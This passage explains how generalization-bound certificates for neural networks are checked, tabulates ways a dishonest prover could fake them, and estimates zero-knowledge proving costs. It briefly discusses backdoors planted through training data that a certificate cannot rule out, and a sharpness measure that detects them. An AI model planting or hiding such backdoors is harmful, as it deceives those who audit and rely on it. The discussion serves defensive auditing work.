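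The prover can also train the surrogate to imitate the target on the unlabelled inputs. The code length then enters the bound twice, because the surrogate depends on both samples. Bazinet and colleagues did this with some 2.8 million product reviews and two language models that classified them as positive or negative. DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059. GPT-2 had a test loss of 0.010 and a bound of 0.152, not far below 0.18, the maximum of the loss they used. For losses such as the cross-entropy, estimating the disagreement in practice requires labelled held-out examples, which could usually be used to test the target directly.

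Disagreement is also useful when neither model has a certificate. In the same experiments, 4-bit versions of the two language models had bounds of about 2% on their disagreement with the originals, so rounding the weights raised the error rate by at most about two points.

### A certificate based on sparse features

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, use a stand-in model that differs from the original in only one layer. It replaces that layer's output with an approximation from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct the output from a few features in a large dictionary. They restrict the autoencoder to a pool of P of its m features and apply the list bound to all pools of that size. To bound the original model's loss, they add two terms to the stand-in's bound: the measured difference in loss between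 the two models and an allowance for texts that need features outside the pool.

In their experiments, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal chose the pool using 6,250 short text sequences and evaluated the bound on 70,000 others, which they describe as strictly separate, so the pool did not depend on the sample. The theorem doesn't require this separation, because the list bound covers every pool of size P, including one chosen after seeing the sample. Only the language model and the autoencoder must be fixed in advance. When the pool is also fixed in advance, as it was here, the list has a single entry and the bound doesn't need the penalty for choosing among pools.

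For GPT-2 with 124 million weights, the bound is 14.86 bits per token, just below the 15.62 of uniform guessing, and that penalty accounts for 6.96 of those bits. The penalty is so large partly because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal replace the number of possible pools with the upper limit (em/P)^P, which is very loose when the pool contains nearly the whole dictionary, as it does here (24,390 of 24,576 features). Using the exact number of pools lowers the penalty to about 1.5 bits and the bound to about 9.4. Hoeffding's inequality, applied directly to GPT-2 as a fixed model, gives less than 7.9 bits.

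Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that the direct bound is tighter. They defend theirs as an explanation of why the model generalizes, but the penalty hardly depends on the model's input. For random tokens, it was 6.95 bits instead of 6.96. The total bound rose to 25.23 bits, mainly because the measured loss more than doubled, and a plain test would also show that increase in loss.

Contamination could also invalidate this certificate. The 70,000 sequences come from C4, a public collection of web text that Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal chose to represent the models' training distribution. If the language model or the autoencoder was trained on any of the sampled pages, it was not fixed independently of the sample, and neither their bound nor the direct one is guaranteed to hold.

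## How a verifier checks the certificate and how a prover could cheat

Contamination is hard to catch because it leaves the arithmetic of a certificate intact. A verifier who has the weights and the data can recompute every number and still accept a false bound if the prior or the decoder already contained information about the sample. The verifier therefore also has to check where the data came from and whether the prover fixed the prior and the decoder before seeing the sample.

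### Why the verifier can ignore how the prover trained

Suppose the prover fixes the prior P before anyone draws the sample S from D. The PAC-Bayes theorem then gives a soundness guarantee:

Pr_S[ some Q has kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) > (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n ] ≤ δ.

The event in brackets depends only on P, D and S, so nothing the prover does after the draw can affect it. If S is a good sample, the inequality holds for every Q, so neither faulty training nor a search with unlimited computing power can produce a false bound. A prover who knew D exactly might recognise a bad sample and exploit it, but bad samples occur with probability at most δ. The Occam bound gives the same guarantee for every network the decoder can produce.

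The prover can also certify more than one network with the same P and S. If a company certifies a thousand versions of a network this way, the bounds all hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

Researchers usually set δ between 0.01 and 0.05, which is lenient when the prover may cheat. A verifier can require a much smaller δ without loosening the bound much. In the earlier worked example, with 60,000 images and a KL term of 5,000 nats, lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a trillion raises the 15.0% bound by less than 0.05 percentage points.

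### The check, step by step

A verifier who can see both the weights and the data can proceed as follows.

1. Confirm where the sample came from: who drew the n examples, from what population, and whether any are copies or near-copies of others. This takes records and judgement more than computation.
2. Confirm that the prover fixed the prior or the decoder, the grid of settings and δ before anyone drew the sample. If the prover published a commitment to these files, the verifier recomputes it from the files and compares, which takes seconds.
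3. Recompute the complexity term. For Gaussian P and Q, the KL formula takes about ten operations per weight. For a compressed network, the verifier runs the decoder and counts the bits in the file. Unpacking a quantised file takes one pass over the weights, while decoding a requential code takes about as much computation as training.
4. Measure the empirical risk of the certified network on S, or estimate it from a random part of S. This is usually the most expensive step.
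5. Add the union-bound charge for every choice among priors, decoders or settings that the prover made after the draw. This takes a few additions.
6. Invert the bound. The verifier doesn't need to repeat the prover's Newton steps. It is enough to check that the claimed limit b is at least R̂ and that kl(R̂‖b) is at least K, the complexity term plus all charges, divided by n.
7. Confirm that the network in use is the certified one, by comparing the weight files. If the certificate covers random weights, the network must also draw new ones for each input.

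For Dziugaite and Roy's smallest one-layer network, recomputing the KL term takes about as much work as classifying five images. Repeating their measurement of the empirical risk R̂(Q), which uses 150,000 random sets of weights, takes about 2,500 times as much computation as training the network did. A verifier can avoid this by drawing a new set of weights for each randomly chosen training image. Each pair gives an error with probability exactly R̂(Q), and the formula for the sampling correction depends only on the number of independent draws. So 150,000 pairs justify the same correction as 150,000 passes over the whole sample.

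Step 5 needs care when a setting is continuous. Dziugaite and Roy treated the prior's variance λ as continuous during training, but their union bound covers only a grid of values. At the end, they therefore rounded λ to whichever neighbouring grid value gave the better bound. A verifier should reject a λ that is not on the grid and recompute the KL term with the rounded value.

However, omitting the union-bound term for a search over settings does little harm. Even for 42 million combinations, the number Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues consider in a footnote, the term would add only 17.6 nats. A prior that depends on the sample can do much more harm.

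### Ways to cheat

For each input that the verifier might take on trust, the table gives a way the prover could cheat and a defence against it. The numbers follow from the formulas and from networks described earlier.

| Trusted input | Cheat | Possible result | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| P does not depend on S | Centre P on the trained weights, so that KL = 0 | Bound of 11.8% for a network that errs half the time | Commitment before the draw, or a public seed |
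| A learned prior never used S₂ | Train the prior on all the data | Bound of 0.06% for a network that errs 14% of the time | Draw S₂ after the commitment |
| The decoder does not depend on S | Build the model into the decoder and send one bit | Bound below 0.01% for a lookup table that errs 90% of the time | Commitment, or counting the decoder's length |
| S is a random draw from D | Delete or relabel the examples the network gets wrong | Bound below 0.01% for a network that errs 15% of the time | Sample drawn by the verifier or a third party |
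| S is the only draw | Draw 20 samples and report the best bound | Up to a 64% chance of a false bound at δ = 0.05 | A record of all draws, and a smaller δ |
| The examples for a spot check are random | Tune the network to those examples | Empirical risk far too low | Verifier chooses them after the prover fixes the network |
| The certified network is the one in use | Certify one network and deploy another | Any bound for any network | Comparison of weight files |

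The 11.8% in the first row is the bound with P equal to Q for the network that Dziugaite and Roy trained on random labels. It is barely above the training error of 11.2%, but an honest prover would get a vacuous bound for this network. The verifier can't reliably detect the cheating by looking at the prior, because training leaves most weights close to their random starting values, so trained weights can look much like random ones.

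### Fixing the prior and the decoder

The simplest defence is a commitment. The prover puts the prior, the decoder, the grid and δ in a file, computes its hash (a short value that in practice no other file will match), and has a public log or a notary record the hash with the date. The file can stay secret until the check. The record shows that the file existed by that date, which is useful only if the sample did not yet exist. The verifier therefore also needs evidence that the sample is newer, for example that it consists of news articles published or measurements taken after that date.

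A prover could log commitments to many priors and later reveal only the one that gives the lowest bound. The gain is small, because choosing among T priors fixed in advance understates the bound's complexity term by at most ln T nats, or about 14 nats for a million commitments. The verifier can correct for this by counting the prover's log entries and adding ln T to that term.

Timestamps don't help with public benchmarks. MNIST is older than every prior in the studies described here, so a reader has to trust that the researchers' starting weights were random. A public seed removes most of the need for that trust. If a standard random-number generator produces the starting weights from a 64-bit seed, the verifier can regenerate them and apply a union bound over all 2^64 seeds. This adds 44 nats to the KL term, which raises the bound by less than 0.1 percentage points in the worked example,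 and the bound then holds however many seeds the prover tried. The prover can't find a seed that happens to give well-trained weights, because choosing a seed can account for only about 44 nats of a KL term of several thousand.

A similar penalty works for decoders. Lotfi and colleagues leave the architecture, including the random starting weights and the random projection, out of their code length. A suspicious verifier can account for these by adding the length of the decoder program, written in a programming language fixed before the sample was drawn. The bound then holds even if the prover wrote the decoder after seeing the data, because the program is part of the code.

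Counting the decoder can loosen the bound considerably when the sample is small. In the earlier Occam example with 50,000 pictures and a code of 8,000 bits, a 1 KB decoder program would raise the bound from 43.6% to 53.5%. For a language model trained on nine billion tokens, even a 100 KB program adds less than 0.001 nats per token under the bound of Finzi and colleagues, so there is little reason to leave the decoder uncounted at that scale.

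The method fails when the decoder contains a pretrained base model, because counting gigabytes of weights toward the model's size would make any bound from half a million examples useless. The verifier must then require examples newer than the base model's release.

Learned priors are harder to check than random ones. In the published experiments, the researchers held the full data set before splitting it, and the resulting weights don't prove that the prior never used S₂. The verifier could retrain the prior from S₁, but this requires a full training run and exactly reproducible arithmetic. Drawing S₂ after the prover has committed to the prior is easier, but S₂ could then serve as an ordinary test set for the network at the prior's centre.

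### Where the sample comes from

Tan and colleagues assume in their scheme that the data is authentic, and suggest ensuring this through external authentication, trusted data sources or additional proofs. For example, a hospital registry could sign each record when a doctor enters it. The prover could still withhold some of the records, because a signature only shows that the signed record is genuine.

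A prover can make the bound look much better by leaving records out. Suppose it holds 60,000 genuine images and a fixed network that misclassifies 9,000 of them. It discards those 9,000 and presents the other 51,000 as the sample. Every remaining image is authentic and correctly labelled, and the network makes no errors on them. A valid bound would have to allow for every possible choice of 51,000 images out of 60,000, which adds about 25,000 nats and raises the limit on the error rate from nearly zero to 39%.

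A prover can also inflate n with near-copies. If it makes 100 slightly shifted versions of each of 500 photographs, it has 50,000 files but only 500 independent examples. In the Occam example, the added term is 24 percentage points for n = 50,000 and 236 for n = 500. This can happen without bad intent, since developers routinely enlarge training sets this way. Dependence can also be more subtle. Langford gives the example of weather records, where independence is a reasonable approximation for days that are far apart but does not hold exactly.

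Public randomness can make the draw of S checkable. The prover commits to P and to a large pool of examples, and a random number published afterwards, such as a lottery result, determines which n examples form S. Sampling with replacement makes the draws independent. However, D is now the uniform distribution over the pool, so the bound applies only to the pool. A prover could put a lookup table for the whole pool into P and get a correct certificate that guarantees nothing about new data. Lotfi and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for text. If they cut a corpus into fixed-length sequences and treat these as the examples, the only randomness comes from sampling that fixed corpus, so they consider their document-level bounds more meaningful.

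The verifier gets the strongest assurance by drawing the sample itself, as in Langford's game. But it could then hold out a few thousand examples and test the network on them, which would usually give a tighter bound. The certificate is more useful when a third party that both sides trust controls a dataset that nobody can add to, such as the records of a completed clinical trial.

### Redrawing until the bound looks good

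A prover who controls the draw can also draw many samples honestly and report only the most favorable results. When δ = 0.05, each sample gives a false bound with probability at most 5%, so the probability that at least one of 20 independent samples does is at most 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

A bound from a plain test can fail almost as often as δ allows. Langford describes the binomial tail bound as essentially perfectly tight, because it fails on almost exactly a fraction δ of draws when the true error is large enough. PAC-Bayes bounds for networks probably fail much less often, since most are several times the measured test error, but a verifier can't rely on that slack against a prover who is looking for cases where the bound fails.

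If the verifier knows the number of draws, it can divide δ by that number, which for 20 draws adds only 3 nats to ln(1/δ). If it doesn't know the number, a very small δ still gives good protection. With δ at one in a trillion, even a million redraws leave at most a one-in-a-million chance of a false bound, and each redraw requires a new labelled sample.

Stopping data collection early is a variant of the same cheat. The prover collects examples one at a time, recomputes the bound after each one and stops when the bound looks good. The verifier can require the prover to fix n in advance, or apply the weighted union bound over all possible sample sizes. With weights proportional to 1/n², this adds about 22 nats at n = 60,000.

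### The cost of checking a language model

A language model with N weights uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so evaluating it on D tokens takes about 2ND operations. Training also computes gradients, which takes about 4ND more, so one pass of training takes about 6ND. Qiu and colleagues also count a forward pass as one third of a training step. These estimates leave out the operations that compare tokens with one another, which increase with the length of the text. A verifier who measures the empirical risk on the whole training set therefore does about a third as much computation as the prover did in one pass of training.

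A random spot check is much cheaper. By Hoeffding's inequality, the number of evaluations needed to limit an average 0–1 loss to within ε of the measured value, with failure probability δ, is

ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of one percentage point and 99% confidence, this is 4.605/0.0002, or about 23,000 evaluations, whatever the size of the model or the training set. The Chernoff bound needs fewer when errors are rare, about 3,200 if the measured error is 3%. Losses with a wider range need more. For example, bounding the smoothed loss of a GPT-2 model to within 0.1 bits, with the range of 18.8 bits used earlier, takes about 81,000 evaluations.

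The table shows the compute required for a model with seven billion weights and 140 billion training tokens. It is based on assumed values of 1,000 tokens of context per checked token and 3 × 10^14 useful operations per second per processor.

| Task | Operations | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| Training, one pass | 5.9 × 10^21 | 227 days |
| Measuring the loss on all training tokens | 2.0 × 10^21 | 76 days |
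| Spot check of 23,000 training tokens | 3.2 × 10^17 | 18 minutes |
| Fresh test on 23,000 new tokens | 3.2 × 10^17 | 18 minutes |
| Recomputing 460 of the prover's answers | 6.4 × 10^15 | 21 seconds |

The last row requires help from the prover, who runs the model on every training token and commits to the list of answers. The verifier counts the errors in the list, then recomputes a random sample of the answers. If 460 recomputed answers all match, Langford's bound for tests without errors implies, with 99% confidence, that at most 1% of the list is false. The true empirical risk is then at most one percentage point above the claimed one. Small numerical differences between computers can make an honest prover's answer differ from the verifier's, so the verifier may want to allow one mismatch, which raises the number of checks to about 660.

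The verifier should choose which examples to check after the prover has committed to the model, so that the prover cannot know them in advance. Lotfi and colleagues measure the loss on 10,000 randomly chosen documents and add two terms to it. The term that contains the code length holds for all models at once, but the term for the sampling error comes from Hoeffding's inequality for one fixed model. A prover who knew the 10,000 documents could train the model to do well on those and badly on the rest, and the sampling-error term would not account for this.

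Lotfi and colleagues also chose the smoothing level after seeing the losses on these documents. At δ = 0.05, allowing for eight possible levels would raise the sampling term from about 0.23 to 0.30 bits. Their formula assigns only about 1/800 of the failure probability δ to the code-length term. This adds less than 7 nats to that term, which is negligible beside a code of tens of thousands of bits, and leaves almost all of δ for the sampling term, where it matters more.

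### What the certificate saves

The spot check bounds only the empirical risk, so the verifier must still add the penalty for the KL term or the code length. A test on fresh data uses the same formula and as many evaluations, but it gives a better result because it bounds the population risk directly. A certificate therefore saves fresh labelled data but not computation.

A certificate may save the verifier only a few labels. The 15.0% certificate in the worked example uses 60,000 images and 5,000 nats. A network that makes one error on 30 new images has a binomial tail bound of just under 15% at the same δ of 0.05, so the certificate replaces about 30 labels. It replaces more when δ is very small, because reducing δ loosens the PAC-Bayes bound much less than it loosens the bound from a small test. With δ at one in a trillion and an error rate of 3.4%, a fresh test would need about 380 images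 to give a bound of 15%.

Ordinary text needs no separate labels, because the next token is the label, and people write new text every day. A verifier therefore has little reason to accept a certificate for a pretrained language model instead of testing it, unless the verifier cares about a closed collection of documents. There is a better reason to accept a certificate when labels depend on a rare disease, an expensive experiment or years of waiting.

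### Rare inputs and changed distributions

A valid certificate bounds the average error over D, and the errors may be concentrated in one group of inputs. A network with a 15% bound on handwritten digits could still misclassify every 7, since only about a tenth of the digits are sevens. The verifier can apply the theorem to the sevens alone, but the KL term stays the same even though there are fewer examples. With about 6,000 sevens, the same 5,000 nats and the same training error of 2.8%, the bound for that digit is 62%, which is higher than the 50% error rate of guessing between two possible answers.

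No such bound can rule out failures on very rare inputs. Even with no training errors and a KL term of zero, 60,000 examples give a limit of 0.015% at δ = 0.05, so the network could still fail on one input in 6,500. A prover could therefore include a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. For example, the prover could train the network to misclassify any picture with a small yellow square in one corner. If such pictures make up a millionth of D, the backdoor adds at most a millionth to the population risk, and the certificate stays true. The certificate doesn't cover pictures to which an attacker has added the square, because they aren't drawn from D.

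A plain test can also miss a backdoor, as Tan and colleagues point out. They report that their indicator, directional sharpness, detected backdoored models that could not be identified from test accuracy. That makes it a useful addition to a bound, but the evidence comes from particular kinds of backdoor. A prover who knows the indicator might find a backdoor that it does not detect.

The guarantee also weakens when the data change. If no input is more than c times as likely under the new distribution as under D, the new error rate is at most c times the bound. A certified bound of 15% becomes 30% for c = 2 and 105%, which is vacuous, for c = 7. A verifier seldom knows c, and c is infinite if the new source produces inputs that D never does. Even a careful attempt to reproduce a distribution can produce a different one, as happened with the rebuilt ImageNet test set. A verifier who expects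 such a change needs labelled examples from the new source.

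## Checking when the data or the weights are secret

The open check requires the prover to show the verifier both the weights and the sample. A hospital may have no right to share its patients' records, and a company may not want to give away weights that it sells access to. In principle, the prover can keep both secret by publishing commitments to the weights and the data, along with a zero-knowledge proof. The proof convinces the verifier that a stated computation on the committed values gave the stated result, and reveals nothing else about them. The commitments must be hiding, so that they reveal nothing by themselves, and binding, so that the prover can't later open them to different values.

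### What the prover would have to prove

For a PAC-Bayes bound, the prover commits to the prior P, the posterior Q and the sample S. The verifier knows n, δ and the claimed limit b. The prover then proves that it knows P, Q and S that match the commitments and satisfy R̂(Q) ≤ b and

n·kl(R̂(Q)‖b) ≥ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ).

Proof systems for neural networks work with whole numbers modulo a large prime. They express the computation as additions and multiplications, with lookups in fixed tables for everything else, such as logarithms. The verifier sends random challenges that a prover with a false intermediate value would almost certainly fail, so it doesn't have to repeat the computation. For example, we can check a claimed matrix product C = AB by picking a random vector r and comparing A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less work than multiplying the matrices. Real systems use more elaborate versions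 of this idea that keep the matrices hidden.

The proof uses whole-number arithmetic, so it covers an integer version of the network. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) built such a version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model with 32 billion weights. Its most probable token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. The prover would have to deploy the integer version for the certificate to apply. Compression bounds lose less from this conversion because they already cover a rounded network.

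The arithmetic can also wrap around, because it keeps only the remainder after division by a prime. Solberg's prime is about 2^31. Suppose a proof measured the KL term in units of 2^−20 nats without limiting its size. The 5,000 nats of the earlier worked example would come to 5.2 billion units, more than twice the prime. The remainder would equal only 936 nats, and the bound would wrongly fall from 15.0% to 6.8%. Solberg prevents this by proving limits on the values in every equation.

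### Which part costs the most

The KL term needs a few multiplications and one logarithm per weight. Solberg's prover handles about 7 × 10^11 table lookups in under seven minutes, so at that rate a billion logarithms would take about a second. A compression bound can take even less computation. If the code stores d numbers in a fixed format, each at one of r levels, its length is d·log₂ r bits whatever the numbers are, and the prover only has to show that each number is one of the r levels. For the networks of Lotfi and colleagues, a fixed format makes the code only slightly longer.

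The forward passes for the empirical risk take most of the computation, as they do in the open check. Random weights add more, because every image needs its own noise. Proving that secret noise is Gaussian is slow. In *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2026) found that verifying one secret Gaussian number took a quarter as long as verifying a whole gradient. They needed secret noise to protect the people in the training data. A risk certificate doesn't need the noise to be secret, so both parties can generate it from a public seed, and the proof only has to cover scaling it and adding it to the secret weights.

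The final inversion takes almost no computation. If the prover reveals R̂(Q) and the KL term, the verifier computes it directly from those values. If both must stay hidden, the verifier can list in advance, for each possible number of errors, the largest KL term compatible with b. The proof then needs one lookup and one comparison.

### Choosing the examples after the commitment

The prover can avoid most of the forward passes by testing only a random sample of S. After it has committed to everything, a public randomness service publishes a seed that determines which m of the n positions in S to test. The prover then proves that it used the examples at those positions and that its error count on them is correct. The sampling correction described earlier turns this count into an upper bound on R̂, while the KL term is still divided by the full n.

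The seed must come from outside the prover. If the prover computed the seed by hashing its own commitment, it could change an unimportant weight and hash again until the seed picked examples that the network gets right. With a failure probability of 1% for the sampling correction, about a hundred attempts could be enough, and each requires only a new commitment.

These proofs also assume that the prover cannot break the cryptography, whereas the PAC-Bayes theorem holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. This is a small concession, since the scheme Tan and colleagues use has an error probability of at most 2^−100.

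### Measured costs of proving inference and accuracy

Proving the empirical risk means proving accuracy on a dataset, and several systems can do this. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave an early general method. The prover publishes a hash of the model's weights and proves the model's output on each example separately. A further proof can combine the results and reveal only the accuracy. One proof took 3.1 seconds for a convolutional network with 19,800 weights, so proving the outputs on all 10,000 MNIST test images would take 8.6 hours. For a language model with 250,000 weights, proving a single token took 46 minutes and required a 219 GB proving key.

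When the weights are secret, users can't compare weight files to check that the provider is running the certified network. South and colleagues suggest that users challenge the provider to prove that individual answers came from the network with the published hash. If the provider uses another model for 1% of its answers, 460 random challenges will expose the substitution with 99% probability.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) showed that if a provider already knows the audit data, its model can have a correct proof of accuracy on that data and still fail on fresh samples. The audit data must therefore be independent of the model. A generalization bound does not require this independence. The prover may know S when it trains the network, provided that it fixed P before seeing S, because the KL term accounts for what the network learned from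 S.

Proofs for language models have quickly become faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds for zkLLM, a 2024 system, on Llama-2-7B. For 512-token texts, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports times that rise from 15.7 seconds at 125 million weights to 131 seconds at 13 billion. Solberg describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that handles about 111 tokens per second on one GPU.

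| System | Model | Weights | Tokens per pass | Proving time | Zero-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues' system | nanoGPT | 250,000 | 1 new token | 2,781 s | yes |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | one forward pass | 388 s | yes |
| zkLLMPoT | largest tested | 13 billion | 512 | 131 s | yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 s | no |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion, 16 billion active | 1,024 | about 9 s | yes |

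The hardware differs, and the FlashProve time is an average over batches of 24 texts. Producing one of Solberg's proofs takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and checking the one in the table takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Solberg's proofs are meant for open models, because about 20,000 of them would leak secret weights.

*DiFR* (2025) calls such proofs impractical and cites an extrapolation that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights would take 18 days. That figure is the time to prove one forward pass, 803 seconds, multiplied by the number of tokens. A certificate would avoid this multiplication because one forward pass over an existing text gives the loss on every token in it.

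### Proofs of training

Proving the whole training run takes far more computation. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) reduced the cost to $282 for a model within 1% of full-precision accuracy, but this was for fine-tuning on small datasets. Tan and colleagues estimate that proving training from scratch on 50,000 pictures would take 26,016 hours for LeNet and, as mentioned earlier, 118,671 hours for VGG-11. They extrapolated both estimates from the published figures for Kaizen, a system that proves one training step at a time.

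Proving a property of the result often takes less computation than proving every step that led to it. Bell and colleagues did this for differential privacy, a guarantee that a model reveals little about any individual in its training data. Their method checks that the gradient is nearly zero at the points where training stopped, however the prover reached them. For logistic regression at the scale of MNIST, verification took 3 hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for an earlier method that checked the training steps. A generalization bound has the same advantage because it doesn't depend on how the prover trained the network.

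### An estimate for one image classifier

As of October 2026, no published system appears to prove a PAC-Bayes or compression bound in zero knowledge. Tan and colleagues list systems that certify fairness, differential privacy, closeness to an optimum and correct training, but none that certifies a generalization bound. The most similar system may be *Certified but Private* (2026), which proves guarantees computed by CROWN, a method that calculates a limit on how far a network's outputs can change when its inputs change slightly. For an MNIST network with two layers of 20 units, CROWN took about a tenth of a millisecond and the proof took 23 seconds.

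We can therefore only estimate how much looser a private risk certificate would be. The CIFAR-10 network that Lotfi and colleagues adapted from ImageNet weights has a bound of 35.1% and an estimated training error of 14%. If we use a seed to pick 1,400 examples and allow a failure probability of 1%, the sampling correction raises the training error figure to about 17% and the bound to about 39%. A larger subsample would bring the bound closer to 35.1%.

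The time per picture depends on the network and the proof system. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) reports about 15 seconds for one frame through a small convolutional network that detects faked video. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) gives 262 seconds for ResNet-101, which has 42.5 million weights. For VGG-11, Tan and colleagues' figures imply 882 seconds per training step of 16 pictures, or 55 seconds per picture. A forward pass takes about a third of that time. The table multiplies these times by the number of pictures.

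| Network | Time per picture | 1,400 pictures | 23,000 pictures | All 50,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network of South and colleagues | 3.1 s | 1.2 hours | 20 hours | 1.8 days |
| Fake-video detector | 15 s | 5.8 hours | 4.0 days | 8.7 days |
| VGG-11 (inferred) | 18 s | 7 hours | 4.9 days | 10.6 days |
| ResNet-101 | 262 s | 4.2 days | 70 days | 152 days |

If each picture takes about as long to prove for the certified network as for VGG-11, proving the 39% certificate would take about seven hours. This estimate could be several times too high or too low, because the times come from different machines and proving many pictures together against one commitment might be faster. The prover can also divide the pictures among several machines.

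FlashProve would take about 59 hours on one GPU to prove a language model's predictions for 23,000 randomly chosen tokens, each with about 1,000 tokens of context. That sample would be large enough to estimate the model's top-1 error on the training text to within one percentage point. The generalization bound would still have to include the model's code length, which is about 200 GB for a model with 401 billion weights at 4 bits each.

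### Directional sharpness

Tan and colleagues propose proving directional sharpness instead of a bound. This sharpness measures how steadily a trained network responds to further disturbance. The prover computes it on the training data as follows.

1. A public seed picks a small batch of B training examples.
2. The prover records the sharpness s, which approximates how much the loss on the batch would rise if the weights moved a short distance in the worst direction. It equals that distance times the length of the gradient. (The default version also scales the gradient by the size of each weight, so that rescaling the network doesn't distort the result.)
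3. The prover takes one training step with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an optimizer that steers towards regions where the loss is flat.
4. After T such steps, each with a new batch, the prover computes the standard deviation of ln(s²/loss) over the steps.

A low value means that the network stays in a flat region. Small batches matter because a flawed network's gradients may conflict across examples. Over the full training set these gradients cancel and the network looks flat, but in a batch of 8 or 16 examples much of the conflict remains.

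To test the measure, Tan and colleagues trained image networks with 1,152 combinations of architecture, optimizer and settings. They then compared the measure's value for each network with the difference between its test loss and training loss. The rank correlation was 0.90 for batches of 16 and 0.81 for batches of 8, compared with 0.64 for the best earlier measure of sharpness. All the networks had a training loss of about 0.01, so the difference between the two losses was almost the same as the test loss.

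They also compared sound networks with faulty ones that looked equally accurate. The table gives the sound network's value divided by the faulty one's, so a ratio near 1 means the measure did not detect the fault.

| Fault | Directional sharpness | Ordinary sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of training labels wrong | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Coloured square that gives away the label in half of the training pictures | 0.08 | 0.96 |
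| Backdoor planted through 1% of the training pictures | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| Large loss of accuracy after rounding to 4 bits | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Lower accuracy, hidden by a hand-picked test set of 100 pictures | 0.29 | 0.56 |

The proof for VGG-11 would take an estimated 88.87 minutes, about 80,000 times less than a proof of its training. That estimate assumes five steps with batches of 8, but the tests on faulty networks used ten steps with batches of 16 by default. With the same proving time per training step, a proof with those default settings would take about 4.9 hours.

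### A loose guarantee or a better predictor

For VGG-11, a bound would take an estimated seven hours to prove and directional sharpness 4.9 hours, which is too small a difference to decide between the two approaches. Both estimates are based on Kaizen's proving times. The sharpness proof also leaves out the training error, which a verifier needs because even an untrained network that guesses has almost no gap between its training and test losses.

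Tan and colleagues are right that the bounds are loose. A guarantee of at most 39% errors is not very informative when the network probably errs on about 15% of new pictures. Directional sharpness would be more helpful to a developer choosing among honestly trained versions of a network, but a verifier can't convert a sharpness value into an error rate. Tan and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold by computing the value for networks of known quality on similar tasks. That may be difficult, because an honestly trained network had a value of 5.7 with ordinary SGD, about five times the 1.1 of one trained with SAM. In the table, wrong labels change the value by about the same factor.

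The difference matters more when the prover is dishonest. The bound holds for whatever network the prover submits, while directional sharpness has only passed tests against particular faults. Tan and colleagues cite evidence that a few final passes of SAM move an ordinary network to a much flatter region. A prover could try this on a flawed network to lower its directional sharpness, and the published tests don't cover that strategy.

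The bound and directional sharpness also measure different things. In the first four rows of the table, both networks had the same accuracy on the standard test pictures, so their population risks were probably about equal, and a bound on population risk need not differ between them. Directional sharpness detected faults that appear only with a trigger, after rounding or when the data change. It is more useful as a warning about such faults than as a replacement for a bound, but it can't rule all of them out. For example, Bell and colleagues describe a backdoor whose trigger is a digital signature, so nobody without the secret key can find it by querying the model.

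If the verifier can supply fresh labelled examples after the prover has committed to the weights, a plain test is better than either, as in the open check. The test needs no more forward passes than the private bound. With 1,400 fresh pictures and an error rate of 15%, the limit would be about 18% instead of 39%.

### Authenticating data that nobody may see

Both proofs need a sample that the verifier can trust, and secrecy makes this harder because the verifier can't check the sample for near-copies or wrong labels. A bound requires assuming that the data are authentic, as Tan and colleagues do, and also needs evidence that the prior was fixed before the sample was drawn.

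A trusted registry could supply much of this evidence by hashing the complete list of n records and signing the hash with a date. The prover then couldn't leave out unfavourable records, because the seed would pick positions from the complete list. The proof must show that the committed sample matches the signed hash, which takes little computation. Solberg reports 2.8 microseconds for each step of BLAKE3, a hash function that processes 64 bytes per step. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images of 3,072 bytes each, this comes to about seven seconds. The registry would still have to vouch that the records are independent examples from the right population, because no proof about the files can establish this.

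## How such a certificate differs from PAC verification and self-proving models

A private certificate needs a trusted registry because the verifier relies on data that the prover holds. In PAC verification, which Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff introduced in 2021, the verifier draws its own sample, so it does not have to trust the prover's data. However, the two methods prove different claims.

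### Near-optimality and a limit on risk

PAC verification starts from a class of classifiers known to both parties, such as all weight settings of a particular architecture. Let opt be the lowest population risk in that class. *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2026) restates the definition, in which the verifier and the honest prover have separate samples from D. They exchange messages, and the verifier then either rejects or outputs a classifier h. The protocol must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ.

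- Completeness: with the honest prover, the verifier does not reject, and R(h) ≤ opt + ε.
- Soundness: whatever the prover does, the verifier either rejects or outputs an h with R(h) ≤ opt + ε.

A risk certificate instead claims that R(h) ≤ b for a stated number b. Either claim can be true while the other is false. For example, if the labels are fair coin tosses, every classifier has a population risk of 50%. Every classifier in the class is then as good as the best, so a PAC verifier may accept any of them, but any certificate with b below 50% is false.

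The first MNIST network of Dziugaite and Roy is an example of the opposite case. Its certified error bound of 16.1% is almost certainly true. But the noise in its weights raised its test error from 1.8% to 3.4%, so a claim that the noisy network is within one percentage point of the best in its class would almost certainly be false.

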